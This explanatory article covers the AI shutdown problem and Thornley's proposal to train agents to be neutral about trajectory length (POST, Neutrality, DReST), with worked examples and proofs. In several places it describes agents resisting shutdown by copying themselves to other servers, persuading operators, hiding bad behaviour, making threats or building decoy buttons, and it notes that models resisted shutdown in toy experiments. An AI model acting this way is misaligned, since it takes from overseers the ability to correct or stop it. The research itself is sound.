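# Training AI agents to be neutral about when they are shut down

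## Why most goals make an agent care when it is shut down

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting over many steps. People who run agents want to be able to switch them off, for example when an agent goes wrong or a better one is ready. But an agent that can achieve more by running longer has a reason to stay on, and a capable agent may find ways to prevent people from switching it off. Building an agent that does useful work and still lets people switch it off is what researchers call the *shutdown problem*.

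One line of work, mainly by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, tries to remove agents' reason to resist shutdown by training them to be neutral about when it happens. The debate over this idea depends on a few definitions from machine learning and decision theory, which a simple example of a robot can introduce.

### A robot that collects coins

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot in a small grid with walls and three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. The robot moves up, down, left or right at each timestep and shuts down after four timesteps. One cell holds a delay button, and if the robot steps on it, the robot shuts down after eight timesteps instead. The robot does best by taking the coin worth 2 if it ignores the button, but pressing the button gives it time to reach the coin worth 3.

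The robot is the *agent*. Its *policy* is the rule that sets the probability of each move in every situation. *Reward* is the number that the training procedure returns after a move, and training adjusts the policy to get more reward. The simplest scheme gives reward equal to the value of each coin collected and no reward for anything else. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train their ordinary comparison agents this way in similar grids. A *trajectory* is one possible run of the agent, a sequence of states and actions that ends at shutdown. Its *trajectory length* is the number of timesteps before the shutdown signal arrives, here four or eight. Outside a toy grid, an agent rarely knows which trajectory will follow from an action, so it chooses between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories, with probabilities that reflect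 the agent's own expectations.

In this literature, *preference* refers only to behaviour and doesn't require the robot to feel anything. The robot prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when it can have either. It lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random.

With the plain coin reward, the best policy in the grid is to press the delay button every time, because doing so yields a reward of 3 instead of 2. A robot that learns this policy prefers the long trajectory to the short one, although running longer brings no reward in itself.

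### Survival as a means

That robot values staying on *instrumentally*, as a means to a coin. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point in a often-quoted line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If the grid held a single coin, four steps away or less, the delay button would be useless to the robot. A robot that valued running *intrinsically*, for its own sake, would press the button even in an empty grid. The worry about shutdown does not depend on robots valuing running intrinsically.

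Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the paper that first posed the shutdown problem, argue that almost any goal gives an agent an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can score higher on that goal by continuing to operate. Later work gives this some formal support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues in which an agent's first move takes it into one of two rooms or into a state where it stays off forever. Agents that maximize their average reward over the long run tend to avoid the off state, because it leaves them no other options. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers any reward function that makes shutdown the best move in some new situation. If the reward for the off state is swapped with the reward for a state that the agent can keep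 revisiting, avoiding shutdown becomes best, because the agent can collect the revisited state's reward repeatedly. So in that model the reward functions that favour shutdown cannot outnumber the ones that favour avoiding it.

Both results count possible goals rather than measuring the goals that training produces. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) raises the related objection that an agent may have many final goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that survival can serve one goal while setting back the agent's goals as a whole. That seems right, so "most goals" is a claim about what to expect without further information about the agent. It is still enough to make the problem worth solving, especially since leading models have already resisted shutdown in recent toy experiments, as Cullen and colleagues note.

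### Three requirements

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, states the task as three requirements. The agent must:

1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button;
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

(This button belongs to the humans and turns the agent off. The delay button in the coin grid is a different device.)

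The ban on *causing* a press is needed because an agent that is keen to shut down can be dangerous. If it cannot reach the button itself, its best option may be to behave so badly that someone presses it. The third requirement is needed because a program that does nothing meets the other two. If the only agents that people can switch off are useless, developers may well build useful ones that people cannot switch off.

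Thornley points out that some competent systems already don't resist being shut down. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information about the possibility of being turned off and no way to prevent it. Resistance becomes a concern with agents that understand their situation and can prevent shutdown, for example by copying themselves to another server or persuading the operator not to press the shutdown button.

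### A balance that almost never holds

An obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues analyse a simple version in which the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's score is the value of its ordinary work. If they press it and the agent shuts down, its score is a fixed amount. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give something up to make a press less likely when this amount is too low, and to make a press more likely when it is too high.

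Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 10 if nobody presses the shutdown button, and believes there is a 50% chance that someone will. It can tamper with the button to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Either kind of tampering reduces its payoff for staying on from 10 to 9. Its expected scores then depend on its payoff for being shut down, as follows.

| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Try to prevent a press | Try to cause a press |
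|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.3 | **11.7** |

With these numbers, the agent resists shutdown whenever the payoff for shutting down is below 7.75 and seeks it whenever the payoff is above 10.25. The safe band in between exists only because tampering with the button loses the agent some value. As that loss shrinks towards zero, the band narrows to a single payoff, 10, at which shutting down and carrying on are worth the same. The payoff that achieves this balance also changes with the value of the agent's ordinary work. If an agent with a payoff of 10 finds an opportunity that raises the value of its work to 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15 to it and preventing a press is worth 18.1, so it resists shutdown.

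Soares and colleagues assume an agent that maximizes expected utility, meaning that it assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility. Thornley gets a similar result from weaker assumptions. The important one is that the agent's preferences are *complete*. Given any two options, a complete agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to one option makes it prefer that option. Thornley also assumes that preferences are transitive (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C, and the same holds if it is indifferent in one of the first two comparisons) and that adding options does not change how the agent ranks the existing ones.

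Suppose the coin robot is indifferent between a short run worth 2 and a long run worth 3. If another coin worth 1 is then placed within reach on the long run, the robot can make that run worth 4, which it prefers to a long run worth 3. Since it is indifferent between the long run worth 3 and the short run worth 2, it also prefers the long run worth 4 to the short run worth 2, so it has a reason to delay shutdown. If the extra coin is on the short run instead, the same reasoning gives the robot a reason to hasten shutdown.

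An agent can therefore lack a preference between a short run and a long one, but a competent agent cannot do so for many pairs. Thornley considers an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short run with a long run. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer among runs of equal length, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it cares which run it gets. The finer the distinctions an agent draws in its work, the more often it will care when it is shut down.

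Another of Thornley's theorems shows when an agent will act on such a preference. An agent that can think one step ahead, and that would rather have a better chance of the outcome it prefers, will try to prevent or cause a press of the button, depending on which it prefers. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself and considers only what the tampering leads to.

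The agent might still lose more by tampering than it gains. Thornley doubts that this will protect anyone for long, because useful agents have to be patient. Suppose the fact-finder would give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step, which takes only modest patience. Suppose also that it doesn't care about one more timestep in which it discovers nothing. Then it is indifferent between finding 50 facts and shutting down at once, and finding 50 facts, idling for a step and then shutting down. It prefers finding nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to either of these. So it would give up all 50 facts to still be running at the next step, and a more patient agent would give up more.

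### Why not just forbid tampering?

Developers could drop the assumption that the agent does not mind tampering with the button, and train it to dislike doing so. Thornley thinks this is worth trying but sees two ways it could fail. First, the aversion may be too narrow. Training can punish an agent for blocking a human's path to the button, but the agent might also hide its bad behaviour, make a threat, build a decoy button or recruit another agent to do the blocking, and no simple formula covers all of these. Second, the aversion may be too weak to hold when the agent has more to gain than it ever did in training. Soares and colleagues had earlier raised a similar objection to penalties for deception, which is that a penalty does not remove the agent's motive to deceive, so the agent has reason to look for forms of deception that the penalty does not cover.

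These arguments concern what developers can be confident of. They do not prove that a trained aversion would fail, but they explain why so much of the literature is about removing the preference itself.

### Preferences with gaps

Neutrality gives up the assumption of completeness, which people often seem to violate. Suppose someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. If she valued pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, she would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. But she may well still have no preference between those two, in which case her preferences are *incomplete*.

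Giving each flavour a single utility number can't represent her preferences if a preferred option must have a higher number and a lack of preference means equal numbers. Pistachio and mint would need the same number, say 5. Mint with chips would need the same number as pistachio, so it would also get 5. But she prefers mint with chips to plain mint, so its number would have to be higher than 5.

An online essay with almost the same title as the 2024 paper *The Shutdown Problem* contrasts such gaps in preference with indifference. Someone choosing between two envelopes that each contain three dollars is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either envelope makes them prefer it. Someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown may still be torn after the accountancy firm raises its offer.

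These everyday gaps are limited, since a large enough salary would presumably settle the clown's choice. To not care about when it is shut down, an agent would have to lack a preference between a short run and a long one however much either was improved, while still having clear preferences among runs of the same length. People disagree about whether such an agent would be coherent, partly because of an old worry that a clever trader can lead anyone with incomplete preferences through a series of swaps that leaves them worse off than when they started.

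### Three ways out

Thornley (2025) builds on these gaps in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposing that developers train the agent to have preferences between trajectories of equal length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The hope is that the agent will then be neutral, meaning that it never gives anything up to stay on or to shut down early.

Compensation is an older approach that leaves the agent's preferences complete. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, watching an AI for signs of betrayal, and asks what would follow if the AI were indifferent to the explosion. The method adds a correcting term to the agent's utility so that the agent always values shutdown exactly as much as continuing to run. This term has to change whenever the agent's prospects do. On Thornley's analysis, the method violates the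 assumption that an agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on the menu.

Deference to requests is based on how agents respond to being asked. Thorstad's example is a dog that has picked up something foul on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but when its owner says to drop it, the dog's preference changes and it obeys. An agent designed to respond the same way could want to finish its work and still stop when asked.

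## The case for preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Thornley calls his condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, he expects developers to aim first for agents that do whatever people want, and next for agents with a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. He proposes POST as a fallback in case both efforts fail.

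Developers could miss both targets for the same four reasons. They may reward the wrong behaviour. Even if they reward the right behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from it. Developers can't reliably check which lesson the agent has learned. And the agent may start working against them partway through training.

Thornley argues that complexity makes all of these problems worse, and that both targets are complex because both depend on what humans want. This is obvious for an agent that does whatever people want, but it is also true of an aversion to resisting shutdown. Delaying shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, while delaying it by satisfying the user does not, and an agent needs a good grasp of human preferences to tell the difference.

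The length of a run is much simpler, since a training program can count timesteps. So Thornley looks for simple conditions that developers could train into an agent and that together imply it won't resist shutdown. Decision theorists have long worked in a similar way, proving, for example, that an agent whose preferences meet a few modest conditions must maximize expected utility. Thornley wants to use such conditions to design agents, and calls this "constructive decision theory".

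He first called his plan the Incomplete Preferences Proposal and now calls it the POST-Agents Proposal. The proofs and numbers here come from the paper's January 2026 version. The abstract of the July 2026 revision describes the same steps from POST to the final result.

### The condition itself

POST requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and none between trajectories of different lengths. The preferences make the agent useful, and the lack of preference between different lengths should keep it from resisting shutdown. "Preference" here refers to behaviour, so an agent that satisfies POST picks at random when it chooses directly between a short trajectory and a long one. Developers can train for this with a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a length, as Cullen and colleagues do.

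If the coin robot satisfied POST, it would choose at random between a short run worth 2 and a long run worth 3, and it would still do so if the long run were worth two million.

POST leaves open which runs of a given length the agent should prefer, and Thornley considers this its main advantage over the other two lines of defence. He tests the argument by imagining that training has gone badly wrong and produced an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If the argument works, people can still switch that agent off.

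### From trajectories to lotteries

Agents outside a toy grid choose between lotteries, so the condition has to cover those too. Thornley calls two lotteries *same-length* if the same trajectory lengths are possible under both, even if the probabilities differ. For example, a lottery with a 60% chance of a one-step trajectory and a 40% chance of a two-step trajectory is same-length with a lottery where those chances are 90% and 10%. Under the extended condition, the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

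Developers could train for this directly, but Thornley also derives it from POST and three conditions he expects any competent agent to meet. One condition covers pairs of lotteries that have no possible length in common. It allows an agent to prefer one lottery to the other only if the agent prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. POST rules out any such preference, so the agent can't prefer either lottery.

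It is harder to say what an agent should prefer when two options share only some of their possible lengths. Suppose an agent that makes money for its user can choose between a certain $3 in a short run and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of $2 in a short run and a one-third chance of $5 in a long run. The certain $3 may seem preferable, because the agent prefers it to the $2 that the gamble gives with probability two-thirds and does not consider it worse than the $5 that the gamble gives otherwise.

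Thornley shows that this reasoning leads to circular preferences. Each option in the table below has one outcome in each of three equally likely states of the world.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
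| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

In two of the three states, the agent prefers each option's outcome to that of the option beneath it. In the remaining state, the outcomes differ in length, so the agent has no preference between them. The same holds when F is compared with A. If this pattern were enough for a preference between options, the agent would prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A.

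Thornley's remaining two conditions rule this out. The first is that an agent's preferences must not run in a circle. The second is that an agent with any preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths must have them in cases as favourable as these. It follows that the agent has no preferences between such lotteries. A table with more states gives the same result if a case counts as favourable only when the pattern holds in nearly every state.

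### Why the agent would not resist at random

Thorstad describes the proposal's intended behaviour as randomizing among the available trajectory lengths. That sounds alarming because people want an agent that never resists shutdown, and this agent will sometimes resist if it sees allowing shutdown as a short trajectory and resisting as a long one.

Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces that choice outside training. Resisting might fail, and an agent that allows shutdown might find that nobody shuts it down. In his example, the agent's options are as follows:

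- Resist: a 1% chance of shutdown at the first timestep and a 99% chance at the second.
- Allow: a 99% chance of shutdown at the first timestep and a 1% chance at the second.

Both lengths are possible either way, so these are same-length lotteries and POST permits the agent to have a firm preference between them.

Thornley argues that this will always be so because of what follows from giving something a probability of exactly zero. Suppose an agent thinks that a certain length is possible if it takes one action and impossible if it takes another. Once it takes the second action, it gives that length zero probability. If it updates its beliefs by the standard rule, called conditioning, no evidence can ever raise that probability. It would also accept a bet in which it loses everything if the run has that length and gains nothing otherwise. Thornley concludes that such an agent would not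 be competent.

The argument assumes an agent that has exact probabilities and updates them by a standard method. A real system might round a one-in-a-billion chance to zero, and it would then treat some choices as being between trajectories of different lengths. Developers would need to check that the system doesn't do this.

This doesn't mean that every competent agent satisfies POST. The claim is about what agents believe, and an ordinary coin robot that is unsure when it will be shut down also chooses between same-length lotteries. But it will still give something up for a better chance of a long run, because it prefers the long run. We still need to show that an agent without that preference won't do the same.

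### Paying to change the odds

Suppose an ice cream shop gives each customer a free cone and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. One customer has no preference among the flavours on the wheel. The server offers to tilt the wheel towards any flavour she names, for a dollar. Thornley claims that she will refuse, and that she will also refuse if she has to pay only when a particular flavour comes up, or if she has to accept a blander version of one of the flavours instead of paying.

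The general condition is that an agent with no preference among some outcomes won't pay to change how likely each of them is. Thornley calls it *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*. Stated more exactly, it compares two lotteries:

- X has the possible prizes X₁ to Xₙ, and the agent lacks a preference between any two of them.
- Y has the possible prizes Y₁ to Yₙ. The agent prefers at least one of X's prizes to its counterpart in Y, and for every other pair it either prefers X's prize or is indifferent.

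The condition is that the agent prefers X to Y whatever the probabilities in X and Y, as long as every prize has some chance of coming up and none is certain.

If the agent is indifferent among X's prizes in the strict sense, the condition follows from maximizing expected utility. All the prizes are worth the same, so paying to change their odds is a loss. Thornley also needs the condition to hold for gaps in preference, where it is an extra assumption. The person torn between careers as an accountant and a clown might weigh security against fun in two different ways and be unable to settle on either. By one of those weighings, a small payment for better odds of becoming a clown is worth making, so it isn't obvious that she must refuse.

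Thornley gives two reasons to expect competent agents to refuse to pay anyway. One is that paying would fit badly with the rest of their behaviour. Suppose that on Mondays the customer can either name a flavour or spin the wheel, while on Tuesdays she has to spin but can bribe the server to influence the result. If she violates the condition, she is willing to leave her flavour to chance on Monday but also willing to pay to influence it on Tuesday.

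The other reason is that training would discourage such payments. Suppose an agent fetches coffee, and a barista hands it one of two identical cups at random. If the agent bribes the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely, it spends the user's money on something the user doesn't care about, so training would remove that habit. Thornley thinks the point generalizes, because if a trained agent picks at random between two things, the user probably doesn't mind which it picks.

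This second reason is weaker for trajectory lengths than for cups of coffee. An agent trained to satisfy POST picks at random between lengths because its developers rewarded it for doing so, and the user may care a lot about how long it runs. Developers might therefore have to train the agent specifically not to give up resources to change the length, or rely on it to generalize this behavior from cases like the coffee cups.

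### The proof of Neutrality

Neutrality means, roughly, that the agent never makes a sacrifice to shift probability between trajectory lengths. The precise version concerns two same-length lotteries, X and Y. Suppose that, for every possible length, the agent either prefers what X offers at that length to what Y offers or is indifferent between them, and that for at least one length it prefers what X offers. A neutral agent then always chooses X, no matter how likely each length is under X or Y. In earlier work Thornley called a similar condition *Timestep Dominance*.

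The proof is short.

1. Divide X into parts by length. X₁ is what X offers if the run turns out to have the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it offers at the next length, and so on. Divide Y in the same way.
2. X's parts all differ in length from one another, so the agent lacks a preference between any two of them.
3. X and Y are same-length lotteries, so each part has some probability in both.
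4. By assumption, the agent prefers at least one of X's parts to the matching part of Y, and for the rest it either prefers X's part or is indifferent.
5. Moving from X to Y would therefore be a costly shift of probability between outcomes among which the agent has no preference. By the ice cream condition, it prefers X.

Thornley reports that Sami Petersen has a different, unpublished derivation of Neutrality from POST. That is some reassurance for anyone who doubts the ice cream condition, although Petersen's derivation needs an extra condition of its own.

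### The paperclip maker

Suppose the agent that cares only about paperclips realizes that people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes one paperclip at the first timestep. It then has a 90% chance of being shut down immediately and a 10% chance of getting a second timestep, in which it makes two more. If it resists, it makes none at the first timestep, because resisting takes up its effort, but it has a 90% chance of getting the second timestep.

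| | Total if the run lasts one timestep | Total if the run lasts two timesteps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting gives it 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown gives it 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 if the run lasts one timestep, and 3 rather than 2 if the run lasts two. Since allowing is better at either length, the neutral agent always allows shutdown.

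This way of choosing resembles a well-known mistake. The philosopher James Joyce describes a driver who parks his car and meets a shady character who offers to protect it for $10. Whether the driver comes back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, he will wish he had kept the $10. Yet he should obviously pay, because paying makes it much less likely that someone smashes the windshield. The paperclip maker seems to ignore the effect of its choice, as the driver would if he refused to pay.

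Thornley answers that the driver has a preference the agent lacks. The driver would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep his money and have a smashed one, so a better chance of an intact windshield is worth paying for. The matching comparison for the agent is between making two paperclips in a two-step run and making one paperclip in a one-step run. Because those runs differ in length, the agent has no preference between them, and so no reason to give up a paperclip to make the longer run more likely.

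The answer successfully defends the agent's reasoning. The agent knows that resisting would probably give it more time, and it makes no mistake about how to get what it prefers. But its user might not want it to choose this way, because a neutral agent will also make an early shutdown very likely for the sake of a small gain.

### When resisting has a cost

The paperclip maker allows shutdown because it would make one fewer paperclip if it resisted. To generalize from this case, Thornley assumes that *Resisting Shutdown is Costly*. This means that for every way the agent could resist, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is a same-length lottery. The agent must also prefer this way of allowing shutdown at one or more lengths, and not prefer resisting at any length.

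This requires that resisting shutdown uses up resources, that the agent has a better use for those resources, and that it loses nothing at any trajectory length by allowing shutdown.

Agents usually have more than two options, so the proof needs a rule for choosing among several. Thornley assumes that an agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and that it picks at random among the remaining options. The costly-resistance assumption and Neutrality together imply that, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent prefers some way of allowing it. So the agent never resists in any situation where the costly-resistance assumption holds.

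Thornley thinks the assumption almost always holds. Resisting shutdown takes time, energy or computing power that an agent can nearly always use for its actual goals instead. Exceptions include a paperclip maker that builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site.

A neutral paperclip maker would allow shutdown no matter how many more paperclips it could expect to make by resisting. Suppose it could make a million paperclips in the extra timestep instead of two. Its expected total would then be about 100,000 if it allows shutdown and 900,000 if it resists. Resisting would still leave it one paperclip worse off at each trajectory length, so it would still allow shutdown.

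A trained aversion to resisting shutdown has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by staying on. The main difference with a neutral agent is that it sees no gain in the extra time itself, so even a slight disadvantage is enough to deter it from resisting. Measures that would be too weak on their own can therefore help, such as a weak and inconsistent aversion to resisting, or a credible threat to stop trading with any agent that people catch resisting.

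Seeking shutdown also uses resources, so by the same reasoning a neutral agent won't seek it. The agent therefore meets the requirement that it neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the button.

### Can such an agent invest?

The remaining requirement is competence. POST allows an agent almost any preferences among trajectories of equal length. In practice, Thornley has to exclude only the preferences of agents that value resisting shutdown for its own sake. Because so many other preferences remain, he expects that some of them will make an agent useful.

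But useful agents have to give up gains now to get larger ones later, and it isn't clear that an agent will do so if it ignores how likely it is to be running later. Suppose a neutral agent wants to increase its user's bank balance and can choose between two actions, Exploit and Invest. Exploit adds $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, while Invest adds nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Whichever it chooses, there is a 1% chance that it is shut down before the second timestep.

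| | Total if the run lasts one timestep (1%) | Total if the run lasts two timesteps (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | $1 | $1 |
| Invest | $0 | $3 |

The user would clearly want the agent to choose Invest, which yields an expected $2.97 against $1 for Exploit. But Exploit is better if the run is short and Invest is better if it is long, so neither is at least as good as the other at every length. Neutrality therefore doesn't determine which one the agent will choose, and Thornley needs a stronger condition.

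Under that condition, *Neutrality+*, the agent calculates an option's expected utility at each possible length, adds these up without weighting them by how likely each length is, and chooses the option with the largest sum.

Adding up utilities from runs of different lengths requires a common scale. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries over runs of a single length satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, including completeness. This is consistent with POST, because the agent lacks preferences only between runs of different lengths. The axioms give the agent a separate utility function for each length, but they don't determine whether an extra dollar in a one-step run counts as much as one in a two-step run.

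Thornley settles this with a method that he adapts from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Consider two options, each with an even chance of a one-step run and a two-step run:

- Early: $1 if the run lasts one timestep, $0 if it lasts two.
- Late: $0 if the run lasts one timestep, $1 if it lasts two.

Both options give the same probability of each trajectory length, so they differ only in the length at which the agent gets the dollar. If the agent is indifferent between them, it values a dollar equally at both lengths.

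Developers can train this indifference in two stages. First they train the agent to choose at random between Early and Late. That alone might leave a gap in the agent's preferences rather than indifference, so they also train it to respond when either option gets better or worse. If Early's prize rises to $2, for example, the agent should always choose Early. Thornley proves that one such pair of options is enough to fix the scale between two lengths if the agent is otherwise consistent, so developers don't need to train every pair separately.

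If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the paperclip case, on the same scale, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the agent allows shutdown under Neutrality+, as it does under Neutrality.

### Why the largest sum wins

Neutrality+ doesn't need separate training, because Thornley derives it from Neutrality, the common scale and two more conditions. The first is transitivity. The second is that the agent is indifferent between a lottery and the same lottery with one part replaced by something equally good that has the same odds of each trajectory length. Exploit and Invest illustrate the proof.

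1. Make Invest slightly worse. Call the result P, a lottery with an even chance of $0 in a one-step run and $2.50 in a two-step run. Invest is just as good as P if the run is short and better if it is long, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest to P. The change in the odds of a short run, from 1% to 50%, makes no difference.
2. Move $1.25 from P's long run to its short run. Call the result Q, which pays $1.25 at either length. The two lengths are equally likely and a dollar counts the same at both, so the agent is indifferent between P and Q.
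3. Compare Q with Exploit. Q pays $1.25 at each length and Exploit pays $1 at each, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Q.
4. The agent prefers Invest to P, is indifferent between P and Q, and prefers Q to Exploit. By transitivity, it prefers Invest to Exploit.

The first step requires a small sacrifice because the proof replaces the real odds of each length with even ones. Neutrality guarantees a preference only if one option is better at some length, so P has to be a little worse than Invest. This is possible whenever one option's sum is larger than the other's. With more than two lengths, the proof moves small amounts of utility from one length to another until the rearranged lottery beats the rival option.

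The choice between Exploit and Invest depends on the scale. Exploit has the larger sum if developers train the agent so that a dollar in a one-step run counts more than twice as much as a dollar in a two-step run. Thornley treats this as a useful control. Developers can get the agent to act as if one length were half as likely by making a dollar at that length count for half as much as a dollar at another.

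They will probably need this control. The proof covers only a finite number of possible lengths, but an agent that never rules out a length may face infinitely many. A sum that counts every length equally could then be infinite. Thornley notes that choosing the scales carefully can prevent this. One way is presumably to make very long runs count for very little.

### Acting as if shutdown were out of its hands

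An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it is shut down. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do will change their chance of dying at any given moment. If that chance is small, that person still saves money and makes long-term plans. But they don't spend anything on staying alive, because they think it would be pointless.

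This approach doesn't require the agent to believe anything false. The agent can know exactly how to delay its shutdown and still have no reason to do so. Thornley counts this as an advantage over planting a false belief, such as the belief that shutdown is impossible. An agent might discover that the belief is false, or it might keep the belief and distort its other beliefs to fit, for instance by revising its view of physics.

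The argument starts from incomplete preferences, but Neutrality+ ranks any two same-length lotteries with a finite number of possible lengths, so the agent's preferences among these lotteries are complete. If a competent agent faces only such choices outside training, the incompleteness is never visible in its behavior there. The incompleteness matters in training, where developers have the agent choose directly between trajectories of different lengths, and it later makes the agent ignore the probability of each length.

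That helps with the old worry that a trader could lead an agent with incomplete preferences into a loss. An earlier online essay by Thornley argues that such agents can choose in ways that avoid these losses. On the later argument, the trader would struggle even to start, because the scheme requires a swap between two options separated by a preferential gap, and an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would not face such a pair outside training.

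## The reward function that trains neutrality

The case for neutrality starts from an agent that picks at random between short and long trajectories, but ordinary training does not produce such an agent. Thornley proposed giving the agent less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length, and otherwise training it as usual. Thornley and colleagues turned this idea into a formula called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

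### Why ordinary training settles on one length

Cullen and colleagues give the example of a small grid with coins worth 2 and 4. The agent shuts down after two timesteps, which is long enough to reach the coin worth 2. If it steps on the delay button, it gets a third timestep and can reach the coin worth 4.

As with the coin robot, the plain coin reward favours pressing the button. An agent that presses it with probability p and always collects the best coin it can reach earns 2 + 2p on average, so training pushes p towards 1. If the two coins were worth the same, every value of p would earn the same reward, and training would not keep p near one half. When the reward for a run depends only on what happens in that run, some fixed choice of length always earns at least as much on average as a random one.

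The training algorithm matters too. Some algorithms estimate how much reward each action leads to and then take the action with the highest estimate, so standard versions can't learn to choose at random. Developers could convert the estimates into probabilities, but Thornley and colleagues point out that the agent would then choose somewhat randomly everywhere, even when one move is plainly worse than another. They want the agent to choose randomly only between lengths, so they use an algorithm called REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of each action directly.

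### Hiding the past from the agent

Under DReST, the reward for a run also depends on earlier runs. The agent plays the same grid many times. Each run is called a *mini-episode*, and the whole series is called a *meta-episode*. The more often the agent has already chosen a length in the series, the less reward it gets for choosing that length again.

An agent that remembered its earlier choices could alternate between short and long runs. Its run lengths would vary, but each time it would reliably pick one length over the other, which is a preference in the behavioural sense.

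Training therefore has to hide the agent's earlier choices from it. Thornley and colleagues' grid agent observes only its own position, which coins remain and whether the delay button is still there. Cullen and colleagues' grid agents see the starting layout, the current layout and the time left before shutdown. None of these agents can see or remember earlier mini-episodes. The start of the thirtieth mini-episode looks the same to the agent as the start of the first, so it has to choose lengths with the same probabilities in both.

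A setting is *partially observable* when the agent can't see everything that matters to its reward. In such a setting, random choice can be the best policy. Suppose an agent faces two mini-episodes, can't coordinate its choices between them, and chooses the long run with probability p in each. The chance that both runs have the same length is p² + (1 − p)². That chance is 1 if the agent always makes the same choice and lowest, at one half, when p is one half, so the agent best avoids repetition by choosing each length with equal probability.

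Hiding past choices from the agent could make training less stable. Many modern algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to use the agent's observations to predict future reward. Under DReST, the same observation can lead to different rewards depending on earlier choices that neither network can see, so Cullen and colleagues worried that the critic's predictions would fluctuate. Thornley and colleagues expected these shifting predictions to push the agent towards choosing randomly, just as the shifting reward does.

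### The formula

In mini-episode number i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is:

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m)

The other symbols mean the following:

- λ (lambda) is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.
- n is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same length as in this one.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- m is the largest total value of coins that the agent could have collected at the length it chose.

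All other actions earn nothing. In both papers, a coin is also worth slightly less the later the agent collects it, which encourages the agent to finish sooner. The calculations below leave out this discount.

By the start of mini-episode i, the agent has completed i − 1 others. If it had spread its choices evenly, it would have chosen each length (i − 1)/k times on average. The exponent is the number of times the agent has chosen this length minus that average. Because λ is less than 1, the reward shrinks if the agent has overused the length (a positive exponent) and grows if the agent has underused it (a negative exponent).

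Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths and four mini-episodes, and the agent collects everything it can at whichever length it chooses. In the second mini-episode, repeating the length chosen in the first gives an exponent of 1 − ½ and a reward of 0.949, while switching gives an exponent of 0 − ½ and a reward of 1.054. An agent that chooses at random gets each reward half the time, or 1.001 on average.

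| Mini-episode | Always the same length | Alternating lengths | Choosing at random (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 1.054 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 1.054 | 1.004 |
| Total | 3.70 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

Alternating earns the most, so an agent that could keep track of its choices would learn to alternate. Without a record of its past choices, the agent does best by choosing each length with equal probability. If it chose the long run with 75% probability, for example, it would earn 3.93.

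The gap widens in longer series. With 32 mini-episodes, the number Cullen and colleagues use, always choosing the same length earns about 15.9, while choosing at random earns about 32.7.

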